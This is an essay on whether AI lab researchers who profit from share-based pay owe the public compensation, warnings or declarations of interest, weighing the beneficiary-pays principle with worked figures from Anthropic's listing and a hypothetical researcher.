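# Whether profiting from risky AI development creates duties to the public

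## How AI researchers are paid, what they fear, and the question this raises

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers receive much of their pay as company shares or rights to shares, so they tend to grow richer as the models improve. Many of them also say that their work carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a person who gains from a wrong owes something to its victims. A narrower version of that question is whether profiting from dangerous AI work gives researchers a duty to tell the public about the danger.

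### Pay in shares

Labs award shares mainly through options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes in advance, usually the market value on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the employee receives once she has met some condition, normally a few years of continued work. The promised shares or options vest when they become her own. Her stake is all the shares, units and options she holds in her employer.

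*Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, a guide from the US National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), gives an example of an option. An employee receives options to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each. A quarter of them vest each year for four years, and she has ten years to use them. After seven years the shares trade at $25, so she pays $10,000 for shares worth $25,000 and gains $15,000 before tax. The $15 difference per share is called the spread. If the price had dropped to $8, the options would have been no use to her, whereas 1,000 stock units would still have been worth $8,000. An option therefore rewards only growth in the share price, and it magnifies that growth. If the price rises from $25 to $40, a stock unit gains 60% in value, while the profit on the option doubles.

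Employees with stock options profit from research progress through the share price. A stronger model brings in customers, or at least the expectation of customers, and investors then pay more for shares. Employees can still buy shares at the price fixed in their options, so the options become more valuable. The gain depends as much on when an employee was hired as on their work. Two researchers on one team can contribute equally and end up with very different fortunes because one joined three years earlier, when the fixed price was lower.

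This wealth is hard to spend at a private company, which often bars employees from selling until it is bought or lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average fixed price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), so the average option had a spread of about $80. With a fixed price that low, an option behaves almost like an ordinary share, and a 10% fall in the market price cuts the holder's profit by roughly 10%.

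Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing during which they may sell only part of their stake, or none. At Anthropic, where the average employee's holding was worth roughly $44 million at the listing price, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Later releases continue in stages over the next year (Michael Kramer, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, MarketWatch, 2026). Most staff therefore entered December 2026 with at least 90% of their shares still tied to a price they could do little about. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. Kramer thought the release of so many shares could push the price down further, regardless of how good the models are.

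OpenAI was still preparing its own listing in September 2026. Its stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cited figures in the *Wall Street Journal*. New employees in the industry usually wait twelve months before any of their equity vests. OpenAI halved that wait in April 2025 and had ended it by December, according to Fortune (2025), so that new staff would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Employees who resign still normally forfeit their unvested equity, so resigning in protest can cost them a great deal of money. Google DeepMind's researchers are in a different position because their parent company, Alphabet, listed long ago and its share price depends on much besides AI.

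### What the people paid this way believe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reported the exchange in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Senior employees also tend to hold larger financial stakes, so if Marks is right, the people who worry most are often those who stand to gain most.

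The concern extends beyond one company. Nolan also described a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the labs were racing while safety fell behind. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

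Those who stay have several reasons. Marks listed commercial pressure and the fear that a less careful competitor would build the technology first. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the risks well and believe that no rival would act as responsibly as they will. Executives at both companies also deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, and hope that stronger models will help make later ones safe. If these arguments succeed, they justify doing the work, but they leave open what people who grow rich from it owe to everyone who bears the risk.

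### Who should pay for a harm

One possible answer comes from the beneficiary-pays principle, the claim that benefiting from a wrong can by itself create a duty to help its victims, even for someone who did nothing wrong. It is best known from the debate over who should pay for climate change. Industrial countries burned coal and oil for generations, and many people there still enjoy the resulting wealth. Most of those who burned the early coal are dead, and for a long time they could not reasonably have known what it would do. A single driver's emissions today probably make no difference to how far the planet warms, so it is hard to hold the driver responsible for anyone's flooded house. But living people still hold the benefits of past emissions, and defenders of the principle conclude that these people should give the benefits up or pay compensation out of them.

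The beneficiary-pays principle has two main rivals, and Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, compares all three by asking who owes and how much. Under the contributor-pays principle, those who cause a harm owe its victims a remedy, so high emitters pay in proportion to their emissions. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the emissions pay, and those who gained more pay more. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the well-off pay, and the richest pay most, wherever their money came from. The choice of principle matters little for a country like Norway, which is rich and has a large oil industry, but a great deal for a country that burned a lot of coal and stayed poor. Such a country owes much as a contributor, little as a beneficiary and perhaps nothing on grounds of ability.

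Heyward doubts that the beneficiary-pays principle is needed in the climate case, at least in the supporting roles philosophers have usually given it. For example, Simon Caney and Derek Bell would have polluters who could not have known they were causing harm pay only up to the value of what they gained. Heyward replies that a decent person who learns that she has hurt someone does what she reasonably can to help, without first checking whether she profited. Heyward does not reject the general idea that benefiting from injustice can sometimes create duties. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, is also critical, and calls the move from making polluters pay to making beneficiaries pay unjustified.

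A reply like Heyward's also applies to frontier labs. If a decent researcher came to think that her work might kill people, her decision whether to warn them would presumably not depend on how much money she stood to make. Anyone who believes that profit creates a duty of its own has to explain what the profit adds.

Applying a principle from climate ethics to AI needs some defence. Integrationists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* calls them, hold that arguments about climate costs end up drawing on general values, such as the idea that people should be accountable for their choices. If they are right, a principle that is sound for emissions should have some force elsewhere, and its failure elsewhere should make us doubt it for emissions too.

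The three principles pick out different people. A researcher who trained an important model and left before any shares vested contributed to the risk but gained almost nothing from shares. Her former colleague's daughter, who inherits a block of stock, benefits without having contributed. A rich surgeon with no connection to AI has done neither, but could afford to pay for safety research. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no equity in the company as of February 2026 and drew a salary of about $76,000. If gains from shares were the only source of a duty, Altman would owe the public less than a junior engineer with options, which few people would accept. This is some evidence that the duty doesn't come from profit alone, though profit could still be one source.

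### Paying, telling and declaring

If a researcher's gain does create a duty to the public, she might owe three things that are easily confused. She might have to disgorge the gain, which means giving up money she is not entitled to keep. She might have to disclose the risk by telling the public what she knows or believes about the danger. Or she might have to declare her interest by telling her audience what she stands to gain or lose financially.

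A person can do any one of these and neglect the others. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fore noted, but the public learns nothing about the models from those pledges. A researcher who posts that AI could kill everyone has disclosed the risk, but readers can't take her shares into account if they don't know about them. Someone may also disclose their Anthropic shares at the end of an essay on AI policy without saying how dangerous they think the technology is.

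The duties are also owed to different people. Money would go to the victims of a wrong or, where the harm is still only possible, perhaps to protecting the people at risk. A warning is for everyone exposed to the danger. A declaration of financial interest matters only to people weighing what a researcher says, so one who never talks about AI outside work has no one to declare her interest to. If she sold all her shares and gave away the proceeds, she would have little to declare but would know just as much about the danger.

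The difficult step is from a duty to pay to a duty to warn the public, and it requires a further argument. Heyward separates the responsibility to act against a wrong from the responsibility to bear the cost of acting, and notes that different principles might govern each. Her discussion of the beneficiary-pays principle is about costs, whereas warning the public is an act. Someone could therefore consistently accept that a researcher should give up part of her fortune but deny that the fortune gives her any special reason to speak.

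Researchers may have reasons to warn people that don't depend on profit, since they help to cause the risk, know things about it that outsiders cannot, and may belong to a profession that requires them to speak. To hold these reasons constant, imagine two researchers on the same team who do the same work and know the same things, but one has a stake worth millions and the other has only ever drawn a salary. If the first owes the public a warning that the second does not, or an earlier or franker one, the profit explains the difference; otherwise, it adds nothing to what they owe.

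To judge between those two outcomes, it makes sense to start with the researcher's gain, because under the beneficiary-pays principle a person who gains more owes more. Deciding whether she has gained, and how much, requires a baseline, meaning a situation to compare with her present one. The next step is to test the principle on plain cases, in which one person has already done a wrong and another has already profited from it. Frontier AI is not a plain case, since the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. The principle would have to extend to risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs. If it does extend that far, the next question is whether the researcher owes money, a warning or a declaration. The size of her stake is best considered last. A larger gain may increase what she owes the public, and it gives the public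 more reason to doubt what she tells them, but both effects are hard to weigh until the other questions are settled.

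## How to measure what a researcher gains from AI progress

A researcher's gain depends on what her shares are worth and on how well off she would otherwise have been. Anthropic's listing made the shares fairly easy to value, at least for its own staff. The second factor is harder to measure because philosophers disagree about which alternative to compare a beneficiary's position with. For a single researcher, the choice can change the estimate by millions of dollars or turn a gain into a loss.

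### What Anthropic's staff hold

At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion between them, or about $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. That average is a poor guide to what the typical employee held. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, held more than $10 million, as Cameron reported. The employee in the middle of the ranking therefore held around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

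The difference comes from a large group of very rich early hires. Hill estimated that 598 non-founders have at least $100 million (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*), while CNBC estimated at least 400. If Hill is right about the 2,800, the other 2,500 employees have at most $10 million each, or at most $25 billion together. The 2,800 must then hold at least $207 billion, an average of $74 million each.

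Employees' holdings depend mainly on when they were hired. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) quotes a breakdown by Andrew Benson, who assumed that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion. At that value, people hired by 2023 would hold $110 million to $400 million each, and people hired in 2025 would hold $70 million to $95 million. The roughly 3,000 people hired in 2026, more than half the staff, would hold $10 million to $20 million. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, which lowers the range for the 2026 group to roughly $7.5 million to $15 million. That fits Hill's estimate that only about half the staff passed $10 million. Both Benson's and Hill's figures come from models, though, and individual employees may hold much more or less.

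### Why the published totals differ

Within five days of the listing, the press had published totals for staff wealth ranging from $232 billion to $433 billion.

| Total | Share price | Whose holdings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $232 billion | $83 (listing) | Staff without the founders | Fore, 19 November |
| Close to $250 billion | $83 (listing) | Staff options and other awards | Cameron |
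| Over $270 billion | $97.17 (first close) | Staff options and other awards | Cameron |
| $331 billion | About $111 (implied by a $2 trillion value) | Staff options and stock units | Smith, quoting Benson |
| About $433 billion | $97.17 (first close) | Staff and seven co-founders | Fore, 23 November |
| About $350 billion | About $88 | "Total Anthropic staff equity" | Fore, 23 November |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the estimates use the same share price and cover the same people. Cameron worked from Anthropic's filing, which listed more than 1.1 billion other awards alongside the 1.8 billion staff options. At $83 a share, each option has a spread of $80.09, so the options come to $144 billion. The other awards come to $91 billion, for a total of about $235 billion, close to Fore's $232 billion. At $97.17 a share, the total is $277 billion.

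The $433 billion combines $270 billion for the staff with $163 billion for the seven co-founders' stakes at the first day's close. At the listing price, those stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. The $350 billion figure is harder to explain, because staff and founders together held about $371 billion at $83 a share and should have held more at $88. Either Fore left out some holdings or the number is wrong.

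It is unclear whether the staff totals include people who have left. Cameron wrote that the listing enriched "current and former employees", but the $44 million average comes from dividing the whole $232 billion among current employees. If former staff held a tenth of the total, the average for current staff would be about $39 million. The average may also be too low, because a count of outstanding options and awards misses the ordinary shares held by employees who have already exercised their options.

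The market value of the whole company causes a similar confusion. Fore valued the company at $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, yet Cameron valued it at $1.27 trillion at the first day's close, when the price was 17% higher, at $97.17. They were counting different numbers of shares, as Fore's figures imply about 18 billion and Cameron's about 13 billion. The larger count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares people have a right to but don't yet own. Staff awards account for about 2.9 billion of the 5 billion difference.

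This also helps explain Cameron's report that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and then dropped to $1.27 trillion. The two figures probably use different share counts, since Anthropic was still worth about $1.76 trillion at the close on the fully diluted count. The choice of count doesn't affect the value of one researcher's holdings, which depends only on the share price and how many shares or options she has.

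All the totals value every share at $83, which assumes that buyers would take all of them at that price. The listing raised $81.3 billion, so investors bought roughly 980 million shares, and staff hold awards over about three times as many. If employees all tried to sell at once, they would get less than $83 a share.

### Stakes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. The $1.5 million average that Fortune gave for OpenAI is a single year's award, whereas Anthropic's $44 million is everything its staff have accumulated, including growth in value since they received it. Someone who got $1.5 million of OpenAI stock every year for four years would have received $6 million in total, which could now be worth far more or somewhat less, depending on the stock's price at each award and today.

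It is hard to tell how much researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta gain from AI, because they receive shares in companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher holds $2 million of Alphabet stock and the price rises by 30%, a gain of $600,000. If AI progress explains a third of the rise, she has gained $200,000 from it. But that fraction is a guess, and investors who bought the stock could not say exactly what they were paying for. An Anthropic employee's shares depend much more directly on AI.

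### One invented researcher

To see what the choice of baseline does, it helps to follow one person's finances. The researcher in this example is invented, and so are most of her numbers:

- She joined Anthropic four years before the listing and has earned a salary of $400,000 a year.
- She holds 125,000 options, all vested, at a fixed price of $2.91, which is the real average for Anthropic's staff.
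- She could have taken another job at $700,000 a year, paid entirely in cash.
- Her shares are worth the listing price of $83, and she could sell them all at that price.
- Tax, interest, pay rises and what she spent on living are left out.

Her options are worth 125,000 times $80.09, or about $10.0 million, which puts her near the middle of Hill's distribution. With $1.6 million from four years of salary, she has received $11.6 million in all. Benson estimates that someone hired in 2022 would hold at least $80 million at the listing price, so the sums below are low for an early employee.

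### Better off than she would otherwise have been

In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby compare the main accounts of what it means to benefit, which come from the climate debate. Simon Caney, a critic of the principle, gives the simplest, which he calls the standard version. It holds that a person benefits from something if she is better off with it than she would otherwise have been. The researcher would have earned $2.8 million over four years in the other job. She received $11.6 million, so she gained about $8.8 million. The two jobs would have paid the same if Anthropic's shares had listed at about $12.50.

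Barry and Kirby point out that Caney uses a different comparison in one of his own examples, where he writes that members of a neighbourhood watch benefit because they are better off than they were before the scheme started. Comparing the researcher's position now with her position on the day she was hired would put her gain at the whole $11.6 million. That is too much, because any employer would have paid her something.

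Caney uses the standard version to argue that the beneficiary-pays principle fails for climate change. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children. Nobody alive today would have existed, so nobody alive today is better off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It doesn't apply to the researcher, who was an adult before Anthropic existed.

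Her case also raises a different problem, the choice of alternative. If her other offer had come from OpenAI with an equally valuable stake, then on the standard version she gained nothing by joining Anthropic. The same would be true of an OpenAI researcher who had turned down Anthropic, so neither would count as a beneficiary, though both had made millions from frontier AI. The standard version here measures the gain from choosing one employer over another, but the beneficiary-pays principle is about gains from a wrong, and a wrong done by the whole industry would enrich her at either company.

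The date of the comparison also matters. Suppose that when she joined, she saw a one-in-ten chance that her options would be worth $10 million and otherwise expected them to be worth nothing. Their expected value was then about $1 million, and she was giving up $1.2 million in salary over four years to get them, so she expected to lose money. This is a good reason not to accuse her of greed, but it doesn't reduce what she holds now. Someone who receives a mistaken bank payment gains the full amount even if she didn't expect it.

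### Better off than under just dealings

Daniel Butt objects that the standard version can count exploited workers as beneficiaries of their own exploitation. If a worker's only alternative to a badly paid, dangerous job is unemployment, she is better off with the job. Butt instead compares people's actual positions with those they would have had if everyone involved had dealt with one another justly and by consent. The worker would then have had fair pay and decent conditions, so she has lost, while her employer, who would have had to provide them, has gained.

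In AI, just dealing presumably means that a lab exposes the public only to dangers that people have accepted or would have good reason to accept. Suppose a lab that met this standard would have moved more slowly, listed at half the value, or $41.50 a share, and hired the researcher on the same terms. Her options would then be worth $4.8 million, and the remaining $5.2 million is her gain from the lab's haste.

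Nobody knows what a slower Anthropic would have been worth, and the estimate of her gain depends heavily on that guess. She gained $2.1 million if it would have been worth 80% as much, and $9.3 million if it would have been worth 10% as much. The other assumptions matter less. For instance, a slower company would probably have set a lower fixed price on her options, but halving that price as well only reduces her gain to $5.0 million.

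Butt's comparison can also turn a gain into a loss. Barry and Kirby discuss Norbert Anwander's example of white-owned businesses in South Africa that argued they would have been better off overall without apartheid. If they were right, they did not benefit from apartheid on Butt's baseline. Yet they made their profits under it, and most people would think this gives them a special duty to its victims. The standard version has the same problem, unless the realistic alternative to apartheid was much worse for white South Africans than a just regime.

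AI researchers could make the same argument as those businesses. They might say that the race between labs wastes money on duplicated work, and that Anthropic's shares would have listed at $100 under an agreed slowdown. On Butt's baseline, the researcher would then have lost $2.1 million to the race, although she holds $10.0 million that she made by taking part in it.

### Holdings in a world that went as it ought

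Holly Lawford-Smith compares patterns of ownership instead of following particular people from one world to another. She asks who would hold what if the world had gone as it should have. On her account, people benefit from the world having gone wrong to the extent that they hold things they would have lacked under that pattern.

It is hard to turn this into an amount for one person. Barry and Kirby suggest sorting people into five groups by wealth and comparing each group's average member with the average member of the same group in the better world. They acknowledge that the richest fifth might have become rich some other way, in which case the two averages would hardly differ. They don't consider this a decisive objection, since it would only mean that the wealthy did not benefit relative to this baseline.

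Anyone trying to measure the researcher's gain faces a serious problem, because the result depends heavily on the comparison group. AI fortunes might barely change the average for the richest fifth of a country, but a comparison with people who share her skills could show a very large gain, because a world that developed AI cautiously might not have offered $700,000 salaries. If people like her would have earned $300,000 a year in that world, she has $10.4 million more than her counterpart.

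### Being caused to benefit

Barry and Kirby also propose that a process benefits someone if it puts her in a good state, however well off she would have been without it. They adapt this account from the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, who argue that an action can harm someone by putting her in a bad state, such as pain or illness, even if she would have been no better off without it. On this account, white-owned businesses benefited from apartheid because it brought them profits, whatever they might have earned under a just regime. The researcher likewise benefits from frontier AI because it brought her $10.0 million in options, even if a slower industry would have made her richer.

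This sense of benefit covers too many people. A student who passes an exam with help from an AI model has benefited from frontier AI, and so has a patient whose doctor used one. This sense is also little help in measuring amounts, because it doesn't compare the researcher's gains with what she would have had otherwise. One could count the whole $11.6 million as her benefit, including salary she would have earned anywhere. Barry and Kirby hold only that beneficiaries should give up some of their benefits or compensate people the same process harms, and they do not say how much.

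They also think each account may be enough on its own to make someone a beneficiary, so a person who fails one test may still pass another. This seems a sensible way to decide whether the researcher has gained. For measuring how much she has gained, Butt's comparison is the most useful, because it isolates the part of her fortune that depends on the lab's taking risks it should not have taken. The $5.2 million is therefore a better starting point than the $8.8 million. But the comparison presupposes that the lab has done something wrong. If Anthropic would have acted in exactly the same way under just dealings, her gain from wrongdoing is zero, however rich she is.

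### The danger she bears herself

The researcher is also exposed to the risk. Caney makes a similar point about climate change, where the harms of industrialisation may exceed the benefits for many people and leave few or no net beneficiaries. The baseline determines whether to subtract the researcher's own risk from her gains. If the baseline is the $700,000 job, and one person's change of job makes no noticeable difference to the risk, she would have faced the same danger anyway and there is nothing to subtract. If the baseline is a world where her company was slower and safer, she would have been safer too, so the added danger should be subtracted.

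Suppose the researcher would pay $2 million to be rid of the extra danger. Her net gain over the safer company is then $3.2 million instead of $5.2 million. If she would pay $6 million, the recklessness that made her rich has left her worse off overall, as it did the South African businesses. Barry and Kirby would still allow that she may owe something, because they think a process can benefit a person even while leaving her worse off overall, and that those benefits may be enough to give her a special duty.

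### What further progress is worth to her

Her potential future gain is a separate calculation that needs only today's price as a baseline. A 10% rise from $83 would add $8.30 to the value of each option, or about $1.04 million in total, more than two and a half years of her salary. She would lose the same amount if the price fell by 10%. The first day's rise to $97.17 made her $1.77 million richer on paper, more than she had earned in salary in four years. The next day's fall to $88.30 reduced that gain by $1.11 million.

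Her stake was also uncertain before trading began. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, gave an expected price of $70 to $78, which would have made her options worth $8.4 million to $9.4 million. A colleague with the average staff holding has over four times as much at stake and would gain or lose about $4.5 million from the same 10% move.

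## Whether benefiting from a wrong creates a duty

The $5.2 million that the hypothetical researcher gained from her lab's haste came from wrongdoing only if the haste was wrong. Even then, she has a duty to give up some of it only if the beneficiary-pays principle is sound. Philosophers test this principle on people who played no part in the wrong that enriched them, which hardly describes someone who trains frontier models. But the simpler cases still have to come first, because when someone has both helped cause a harm and profited from it, we can't tell from her case alone which of the two makes her liable.

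### What the principle claims

Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, gives the most careful statement of the view that people "can come to possess obligations to lessen or rectify the effects of wrongdoing" by others "through benefiting, involuntarily, from the wrongdoing in question".

Butt claims that someone who receives an unrequested benefit from injustice, and is innocent when she receives it, can have a duty to the victims. Butt writes "can" because injustice is so common that almost everyone must have profited from some of it, and it would be absurd to say that everyone owes something for all of it. If she had asked for the benefit or helped to bring it about, her own conduct would explain her duty, and the example would not show that benefiting creates one. Because the duty is to the victims, Butt does not say that she must give up a gain from injustice when doing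 so would undo none of the harm.

Butt also holds that the duty to compensate falls first on the wrongdoer. It passes to the beneficiary when, for example, the wrongdoer has died or has no money. A solvent company that harmed people would therefore normally owe them compensation before its employees did. The beneficiary never has to pay so much that she ends up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

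### The wrong hedge

In the 1970s Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring of women and black applicants. She conceded that few of the young white men who would lose out had wronged anyone, but argued that they had profited from the wrongs their community did. Robert Fullinwider replied with what is now the best-known test case for whether benefiting from a wrong creates a duty. A man pays a company in advance to repair his drive and leaves a note saying which drive it is. His enemy swaps the note, and the workers pave the drive of a neighbour who is away on holiday. Fullinwider thought that the neighbour might generously pay for his new drive but had no obligation to, since he had never asked for it. Butt quotes this case in *On Benefiting from Injustice* and tries to answer it.

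Butt thinks the story persuades people because it seems to offer a choice between paying everything and paying nothing. Suppose the work cost £500, and the neighbour would have refused it at that price but accepted it at £200. Charging him £500 would make him a second victim. If he pays £200, he is no worse off than before, and the victim next door recovers part of his loss.

Butt later changed the example from a drive to a hedge, which avoids arguments about who owns the paving materials. A homeowner and her neighbour have unruly hedges. While the homeowner is on holiday, the neighbour hires a topiarist to cut her own hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves out instructions and £1,000. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the instructions for a note that sends the topiarist to the homeowner's hedge. The neighbour has lost £1,000 and still has an unruly hedge, while the homeowner now has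 one shaped like a peacock.

Butt then adds details to make the case as favourable to the principle as possible. Before she left, the homeowner wrote to the same topiarist to order the same peacock for £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. She comes home and is delighted. When someone knocks, she expects the topiarist and opens the door with £1,000 in an envelope, but it is her neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

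Butt has found that audiences split over this case. Some people think the homeowner must hand over the envelope because she has benefited. Others agree that she must but suspect a different reason. A few of Butt's readers, for example, thought the unposted letter worked as a sort of contract. He offers them a version without a letter, in which the homeowner mistakes her own hedge for her neighbour's and decides to order one like it if the price is under £2,000. She evidently values the peacock at more than £1,000, and she has made no promise to anyone. Other people deny that she has any duty and think paying would be kind, like giving to charity.

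Butt tries to persuade this last group with a weaker principle. He borrows an example from Jeffrie Murphy, in which a man beside a swimming pool watches a child drown when he could have lifted the child out with one hand. Murphy thinks the man violates nobody's rights but is still "a piece of moral slime". Someone who doubts that people acquire obligations they never chose can therefore still blame the man. Butt suspects that the word "obligation" puts people off because it suggests that somebody could force the homeowner to pay. His principle says only that people can be blameworthy for failing to give up, as compensation, benefits they received through a wrong against someone else. That may be enough for deciding what a researcher ought to do with her money, which does not depend on whether a court could make her do it.

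The case is persuasive largely because the homeowner had already set the money aside in the envelope, though, so paying her neighbour costs her nothing she expected to keep. The case looks harder if she has spent it. Barry and Wiens describe a variant in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* in which a man believes his new drive is a gift from a friend and spends the $2,000 he had saved for it on a holiday. They think he still owes his neighbour something, but less than the full price. One suggestion is that he pay whatever he would have been willing to spend on the holiday if he had also had to buy the drive.

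### Why a benefit might create a duty

Even if most people thought the homeowner should pay, it would still be unclear why the homeowner should. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* collects four explanations from the literature and treats them as complementary. They apply to different cases, and not all of them apply to a researcher who owns shares.

Robert Goodin compares the proceeds of a wrong to property with a tainted title. Someone who innocently receives stolen goods or a mistaken payment has to give them back. This comparison works well for simple thefts. In Barry and Wiens's central example, Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, and Susan must return it. The comparison also covers a case in which Bill keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old one, because lawyers can trace the value of what John lost into what Susan received.

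The duty to return stolen property doesn't cover cases where the victims never owned what the beneficiary holds. Barry and Wiens describe a law firm whose senior members make it harder for women to win promotion. Some men get promoted as a result, but no particular woman had a right to any particular post, so the men have nothing to hand back. Barry and Wiens still think the promoted men owe the women something. An AI researcher's shares are more like the promotions than a stolen car. Investors paid for them willingly, and no member of the public can say that part of the researcher's fortune used to be theirs.

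The idea of taint also leaves open who should get the money. In *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, Parr (2016) treats whether beneficiaries may keep their gains from an injustice and who becomes entitled to those gains as separate questions. Someone could have no right to a gain even if it is unclear whether anyone else does.

Butt himself bases the duty on consistency. He argues that people who call an act unjust commit themselves to wishing that its effects had not happened. If they refuse to reverse those effects because they have profited from them, "the refusal undermines the condemnation". He imagines an enemy who tampers with a will so that an estate goes to B instead of the dead couple's child, A. B tells A she is sorry but keeps the estate. Her regret sounds empty, and Butt argues that it also contradicts what she does.

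This explains why the duty falls on beneficiaries before other people who condemn the wrong. A stranger who compensated A would end up poorer than if nobody had touched the will, whereas B could give up the estate and be as well off as she would have been. The weak point is that B can escape the charge of inconsistency by saying she doesn't mind what happened to A, yet being callous surely wouldn't reduce what she owes. Butt answers that anyone who takes morality seriously has to be averse to injustice and its lasting effects. This makes the duty depend on a demand to condemn wrongs, and only indirectly on the benefit.

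Butt's argument from consistency applies clearly to a researcher who condemns the race between labs as reckless but keeps everything she has earned from it. It applies less clearly to a colleague who sincerely thinks the race is justified, because that colleague may be mistaken without being inconsistent.

Barry and Wiens defend a third explanation, in which the duty doesn't come from benefiting. In one case, a terrorist's bomb drives Bill into a nearby café, where he meets Susan, and they later build a very profitable business. They would never have met without the bomb, yet it seems far-fetched that they owe the victims more than other rich people do. Similarly, if a thief steals John's car and John then buys Susan's at the normal price, she owes him nothing, although the theft brought her a customer.

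According to Barry and Wiens, innocent beneficiaries owe something to victims if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. They may hold something, or the value of something, to which the victim still has an unmet claim, as Susan does with John's stolen car. Or they may have received a benefit through a practice that violates other people's claims on it, and those claims remain unmet, as with the promoted men. If a court makes the law firm compensate the women and change its practices, the men can keep their jobs with a clear conscience, even though they still benefit from what happened.

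It is hard to explain on this account why a bystander does not also sustain the harm. The women's claims go unmet while a rich passer-by keeps her money, yet Barry and Wiens do not say that she shares the promoted men's special duty. Unlike her, the men received something through the unfair process, so benefit seems to matter, at least in combination with an unmet claim. *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, a 2020 conference talk, defended the stronger position that benefiting in itself creates a duty.

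Barry and Wiens's account is attractive for AI because under it a beneficiary's duty need not always be a matter of money. They write that people sustain the harm when they neither compensate the victims nor work to reform the practice that enriched them. If the public has a claim that labs should not endanger it without good reason, a researcher whose shares grew because labs violated that claim is in a position like that of the promoted men. She might then discharge at least part of her duty by trying to change how labs behave, though this does not give her a duty to speak in public.

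The last explanation is that the principle lets us assign responsibility when nobody can trace an individual's contribution, as with a single driver's emissions. Similarly, no one can say how much of the danger from a new model comes from one engineer's work on its training data, but her employer knows exactly how many shares she has. This doesn't show that the principle is true, though it is a reason to want it to be. Assigning responsibility by height would also be easy, even though height has no bearing on who is responsible. A defender of the principle still needs one of the other explanations to show that it picks out the right people.

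### Unwanted repairs, luck and people who would not have existed

The title of Butt's later paper comes from David Hume. A contractor repaired Hume's house without his consent and billed him. Hume argued in court that if such bills were valid, tradesmen could wander around Edinburgh mending whatever they liked and charging the owners. He called the doctrine that people must pay for unrequested benefits "quite new" and "altogether untenable".

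Butt agrees that the law should not enforce such bills. But the contractor chose to work on the house so that he could demand payment, while the neighbour with the unruly hedge did not choose any of what happened to her. Butt also accepts that courts would struggle with cases like the peacock, because only the homeowner knows what it is worth to her. He quotes the legal scholar Peter Birks, who observed that "Some people like their poodles permed" and others hate it. Butt therefore treats the principle mainly as a guide for individuals judging their own gains honestly. Money is an exception, since almost everyone values it, and shares in a listed company are close to money. A researcher would find it hard to argue that $10 million of Anthropic stock was an unwanted benefit.

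Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, makes a more damaging objection, which an example of Butt's helps explain. Four people farm separate quarters of an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. B, C and D do the minimum and grow 200 each. Then D secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own land, but mistakenly sends all the water to B. B harvests 400 kilos, while C and D harvest nothing. D kills herself, and C will starve unless someone gives C 200 kilos. A can spare the most, but Butt thinks B should help, because B's surplus came from the water C lost.

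Knight agrees that B should help, but for a different reason. Neither B nor C did anything to bring about B's extra 200 kilos or C's loss. Under luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they did not deliberately take, B should help C because B was lucky and C was not. D's wrongdoing makes no difference. Knight then adds two characters for whom the theories give different answers. Bystander is as well off as the beneficiary because of natural talent, and Unfortunate is as badly off as the victim because of natural misfortune. On the beneficiary-pays principle, Bystander has no special duty to help and Unfortunate has no special claim to be helped. Knight finds both results hard to justify.

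Robert Huseby reaches a similar conclusion about the principle as a whole. He writes that there are good reasons to do what it recommends, but that "many of these reasons are not derived from that principle". If he is right, benefiting from a wrong is only a sign that there is some other reason to help.

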